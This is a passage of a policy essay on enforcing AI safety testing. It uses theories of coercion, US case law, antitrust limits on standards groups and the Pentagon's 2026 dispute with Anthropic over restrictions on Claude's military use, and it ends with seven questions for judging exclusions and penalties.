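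A deadline can be enforced in steps only if both the duty and the penalty can be divided. Testing divides fairly well, since a developer can name an evaluator by March, give it access by June and deliver a report by September. A government customer could hold back 5% of its payments for each missed step, which is easier to believe than a threat to cancel a contract that its own staff rely on. The Montreal Protocol also worked in steps, with timetables based on what was feasible and later dates for developing countries. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* quotes a description of the protocol's commitments as "binding, time-targeted, and measurable".

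Staged deadlines help less when the early stages are trivial, because a company can complete them without preparing for the hard part. They also can't help if the regulator has only one large penalty, because a developer can fall slightly short at each stage without ever doing anything serious enough to trigger it.

An automatic penalty gives whoever made the threat no chance to back down. It suits violations that are easy to recognise, such as a missing receipt in a certificate or an unfiled report. It is dangerous where the facts are disputed or a mistake would be hard to reverse. An automatic ban on any model with a reported jailbreak, for example, would have removed Fable 5 before anyone had checked how serious the problem was.

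### Does a strict date only produce paperwork?

A company under pressure to meet a deadline may write whatever is enough to meet it. Most of the frameworks that followed the Seoul deadline scored badly, and Entrust sent Mozilla a report on time that readers found lacking in substance. Schelling's advice to attach threats to visible deeds makes this problem worse, because the visible deed is often publishing a document, while the purpose of the threat is to get good testing.

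In a study of other industries, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace deterrent enforcement. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else*, a summary of their work, that regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" made companies follow through.

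The risk that companies will file hollow reports to meet a deadline is a much stronger reason to inspect the reports than to drop the deadline. Suppose proper testing costs $15 million and a hollow report costs $1 million, so a company saves $14 million by cheating. If it would lose $70 million in fines and contracts when exposed, a 20% chance of exposure cancels the expected gain. A regulator that recognises a hollow report only half the time would have to inspect 40% of all reports to reach that 20% chance.

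Paperwork can also change companies' behavior if it contains facts that outsiders can compare. In 1986 Congress created a public inventory of companies' toxic emissions. Lyon and Maxwell write that merely reporting the figures caused so much bad publicity for Dow, DuPont and Monsanto that they began to cut their emissions voluntarily. Critics can do much less with a vaguely worded safety framework than with a figure in tons. A deadline for AI developers would do more if it required them to report specifics, such as how many days outside evaluators had with the model and which tests they ran.

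## When pressure to adopt becomes coercion

A robber with a loaded gun makes a credible threat, so credibility doesn't show that pressure is legitimate. Philosophers and judges have tried to define where acceptable pressure ends. Philosophers start by distinguishing offers from threats.

### Offers and threats

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) compares a proposal with a baseline, which is what would happen in the normal course of events. The proposal is a threat if it makes refusing worse than the baseline, and an offer if it makes accepting better and leaves refusing unchanged.

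"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave whose owner beats him every day and now proposes to skip a beating if he does some task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought it was a threat, and suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the target would prefer.

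In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer sets the baseline by what the target is entitled to. He also requires that the target have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A surgeon who tells a patient she will die unless she loses a leg leaves her no reasonable alternative, but he doesn't coerce her, because he isn't threatening to do anything he has no right to do. A taxi driver who keeps a passenger's $5 umbrella until she gives him a good review makes a wrongful threat, but he doesn't coerce her either, because she can reasonably give up the umbrella.

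Suppose a government tells a developer to accept testing or lose access to the country's market. Access is worth $60 million a year and the testing costs $15 million.

| | Access is a right | Access is a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without the proposal | $60 million | 0 |
| Developer accepts testing | $45 million | $45 million |
| Developer refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Threat: either choice leaves it worse off | Offer: accepting makes it better off, refusing costs nothing |

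The government's letter and its consequences are the same in both columns, so rereading the letter can't settle which column applies. Years of selling models freely don't settle it either, though a developer will feel they give it a right to continue. Drug companies also sold medicines freely before governments required trials. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, so selling that model looks more like a privilege. The argument is far weaker for a model that only drafts emails.

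Even a privilege comes with some entitlements. If the government admits every other developer without testing, this one can reasonably expect the same treatment, and its baseline returns to $60 million.

Under Wertheimer's approach, people who disagree about what a developer is entitled to will also disagree about whether it was coerced, so calling a rule coercive can't prove that the rule is wrong. The approach also implies that a convicted burglar in a locked cell isn't coerced, because he has no right to leave, even though he is plainly there by force. But if only the usual course of events counted, a bully could turn his threats into offers by mistreating people for long enough. Wertheimer's version is more useful for judging a government's demands, because it focuses on the developer's rights.

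### Voluntary schemes and justified coercion

A legally voluntary scheme can still have consequences for companies that stay out. The European code of practice is mostly an offer, because declining to sign leaves a company's position under the AI Act largely unchanged. The exception is the Commission's warning that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information. Those requests are ordinary regulatory scrutiny if officials need facts that signatories have already supplied, but they are a threat if the purpose is to make refusal unpleasant. The White House's testing scheme has no formal penalty, but a developer that expects hostile treatment for staying out has still been threatened.

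Coercion can also be justified when it protects other people. A law that fines a factory for poisoning a river is coercive, but few people object to it because the factory's neighbours drink the water. Testing frontier AI models likewise mainly protects people outside the companies that build them. Waiting for every developer to consent would let the least careful developer decide how much risk everyone else bears.

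The factory's fine has a good purpose, but it also comes with safeguards. A legislature passed the law, the owner could read it beforehand, the law applies to other factories too, and the owner can appeal the fine in court. An official who pursues an equally good purpose without these safeguards may be acting illegitimately.

### Funding conditions and informal pressure

American courts have dealt with the first problem, conditions attached to money, mostly in disputes between the federal government and the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of federal highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that such spending must serve the general welfare, and that the condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require a state to violate the Constitution. It added that a financial inducement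 might be so large that pressure becomes compulsion.

The US Supreme Court first found a funding condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, could have lost all their existing federal Medicaid money as well. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), where the Court found no coercion, the state stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget, whereas federal Medicaid money made up over 10% of a typical state's budget. The Court didn't say what share between those figures would be coercive.

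The federal order that tied some broadband money to state AI laws especially raises two of the *Dole* questions: whether Congress clearly authorised the condition, and whether AI safety rules are closely enough related to broadband.

These cases protect states. Companies can rely on a different principle that lets the government decide what it pays for but not use the money to control what a recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Court applied this principle to health charities that had to adopt an official policy against prostitution to receive funds for fighting AIDS. By the same reasoning, a government customer could require tests of the model it buys, but would have a weak legal case for requiring the developer to endorse the government's AI policy.

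*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerns informal pressure by officials. The National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company, but can't use her power over it to punish someone else's speech. To decide whether an official coerced a company, judges consider her words and tone, whether she has authority over the company, whether it took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

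The decision helps developers only in some situations. An official who phones a company and demands a test for biological weapons isn't suppressing an opinion, even if the call is threatening. Pressing a cloud provider to drop a developer for criticising the government is much closer to what Vullo allegedly did. Even a developer that wins on the principle may not receive compensation. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

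### Forced disclosure

Reporting rules raise a First Amendment question because they compel companies to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but stricter about rules that require it to give its views.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found these reports likely unconstitutional because they forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In December 2025 xAI challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and would destroy the value of its trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the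 case continued.

A rule requiring incident reports with a date and a plain description would probably survive such a challenge. A rule requiring a safety framework is more vulnerable, because the framework contains the company's own judgements about catastrophic risk. A state could answer that the company chooses those judgements itself and may redact its secrets. Still, a legislature would face less legal risk if it asked for plain facts instead.

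### Exclusion by competitors

Competitors that write a standard together are making an agreement, and courts applying competition law are suspicious of agreements that shut others out. The American case closest to AI testing is *Radiant Burners* (1961). A manufacturer claimed that a gas industry association had refused to approve its heater based on subjective tests influenced by the manufacturer's rivals. It also claimed that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the heater. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead.

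In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of a fire-safety code. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. But in 1985, when a buyers' cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing, the Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

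A standards group can usually deny its label to companies that fail an objective test, if the test is open to everyone and rivals don't decide the result. The legal risk is much greater if non-members lose something they can't do without. European guidelines similarly favour groups with open participation, transparent procedures, fair access to the standard and no obligation to follow it.

Four developers that publish a common test for cyberattack skills and let anyone use it face little antitrust risk. If they also persuade the main cloud providers to refuse computing power to any developer that fails, they have organised a boycott, and a sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. Developers that agreed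 to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to show how their agreement differed from the engineers' ban.

Asking the government for a rule is safer. Since a 1961 case about a campaign by railways against lorry companies, American law has given competitors wide freedom to lobby together, even for laws that hurt their rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests in 2026 for mandatory federal testing, and for White House reviews of open models, were this kind of lobbying. If officials agree, the exclusion of rivals is a government act, and a court can review it as one.

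### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The harshest exclusion of an American AI developer so far began with a disagreement about how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, not about testing. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already tested each version of Claude before deploying it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the source of most of what follows.

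American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording go into every Pentagon contract for AI.

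On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

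Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The government's response came in stages:

- **27 February, 3:47 p.m.** President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.
- **About an hour later.** Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
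- **3 March.** He signed formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic received the letters the next day.
- **4 March.** Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed the company that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Two days earlier he had written the memo calling it an unacceptable threat.

Taken literally, Hegseth's post meant that a company selling boots to the army couldn't use Claude to write advertisements for its shoe shops. The formal designations were narrower and concerned defence work. The Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days to remove Claude and told contractors to stop using it for Pentagon contracts.

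More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two procurement laws must be filed in different courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

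On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic might do so. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin also read one of its filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the terms on the last day.

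On 25 September, the appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation, even without any bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different law, and no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well.

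Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The Clearinghouse's summary reports the reverse, apparently by mistake.

Contractors therefore still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it elsewhere, and other agencies may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk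 Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

The Pentagon has a serious argument, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) also objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

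That argument justifies buying from someone else. Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. On Wertheimer's test, ending the contract would not have been a threat, because no supplier is entitled to a sale. But Hegseth also threatened to stop Anthropic from competing for other agencies' work and trading with private companies, which it was entitled to do. With billions of dollars at stake, giving up that business was hardly a reasonable alternative to complying.

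The appeals court's reading of the law also matters for shared protocols because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the European code expects such safeguards. If this training counts as manipulation, a developer could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it by following a safety protocol. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. In this case it persuaded the majority on both points, although Lin had found no sign in the record before her that officials had examined milder measures.

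Whoever has the power to exclude developers can use it to press any demand they care about. Passing the military's tests, for example, didn't protect Anthropic.

### Seven questions for judging a case

The philosophy and the court cases suggest seven questions to ask about any exclusion or penalty.

- **Legal authority.** Does a law, or a right the excluder already has, allow this penalty? Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity failed here.
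- **Link.** Does the penalty address the same problem as the demand? Highway money and drinking ages passed in *Dole* because young people drive to places where they can drink.
- **Published rules.** Could the target read the standard before breaking it?
- **Equal treatment.** Do others who behave the same way get the same penalty?
- **Proportion.** Would something milder have worked?
- **Time to comply.** Could a willing company have done what was asked by the deadline?
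- **Appeal.** Can the target put its case to someone who didn't make the decision, soon enough to matter?

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because an emergency can excuse a short deadline or a late hearing but can't create a legal power. The link between the penalty and the demand matters most when the penalty is large, because a large penalty can force a developer to concede almost anything.

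The table applies the questions to the European code, the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026, and Google's decision to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust.

| | European code, for a company that doesn't sign | June 2026 export order | Entrust's removal from Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Clear: fines are for breaching the Act | Plausible, but no court has ruled | Google's right to decide what its browser trusts |
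| Link | Close: officials ask more where they know less | Partial: Americans can use a jailbreak too | Close: poor certificate practice cost it the trust to issue certificates |
| Published rules | Yes, except on how many extra requests to expect | No: a private letter and no stated standard | Yes, but they leave Google broad discretion |
| Equal treatment | Mostly: any developer may sign | Doubtful: other models found the same flaws | Fair: Symantec had also lost its place |
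| Proportion | Good: questions come before fines | Poor: two models went offline worldwide | Mixed: a total ban, but old certificates kept working |
| Time to comply | A year before enforcement | None after the letter arrived | 138 days' notice, after years of warnings |
| Appeal | The EU's courts can review a fine | Court, but probably too slow to help | No independent body within Chrome's process |

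The European code is the easiest to defend, mainly because elected legislators passed the Act behind it and a company that dislikes the code can show compliance another way. Its weak point is the vague warning about extra requests. The Commission could remove most of the suspicion by publishing how many requests it sends to signatories and to other companies.

The best argument for the export order is that officials faced a possible emergency. A mistaken order would cost Anthropic some revenue, but if officials waited and were wrong, attackers might break into hospitals or water utilities within hours, and nobody could undo the harm. American law accepts this reasoning in other fields. Lin's own ruling gives the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before a hearing, because the money might otherwise disappear.

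This could justify shutting the models down on the evening of 12 June. The justification weakens with each day the government keeps them offline without a detailed explanation, and the controls lasted 18 days. It also depends on Fable 5 being unusually dangerous, which the public evidence doesn't support. Officials may have had secret evidence that would change this judgement, but they could have shown it to the company or a judge in confidence. Based on what is publicly known, the order was a poor use of a power the government may well need.

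Google can argue that it acted for Chrome's users. They rely on it to decide which certificate companies to trust, most of them could not make that decision themselves, and no company is entitled to their trust. Entrust had also broken earlier promises. Chrome's size weakens this defence. A small browser that drops a certificate company is making a choice about its own product, but a public website can't give up its Chrome visitors, so Google's decision affects a certificate company much as a regulator's would. An outside review before removal would have been little burden to Google in Entrust's case, since it was already giving more than four months' notice.
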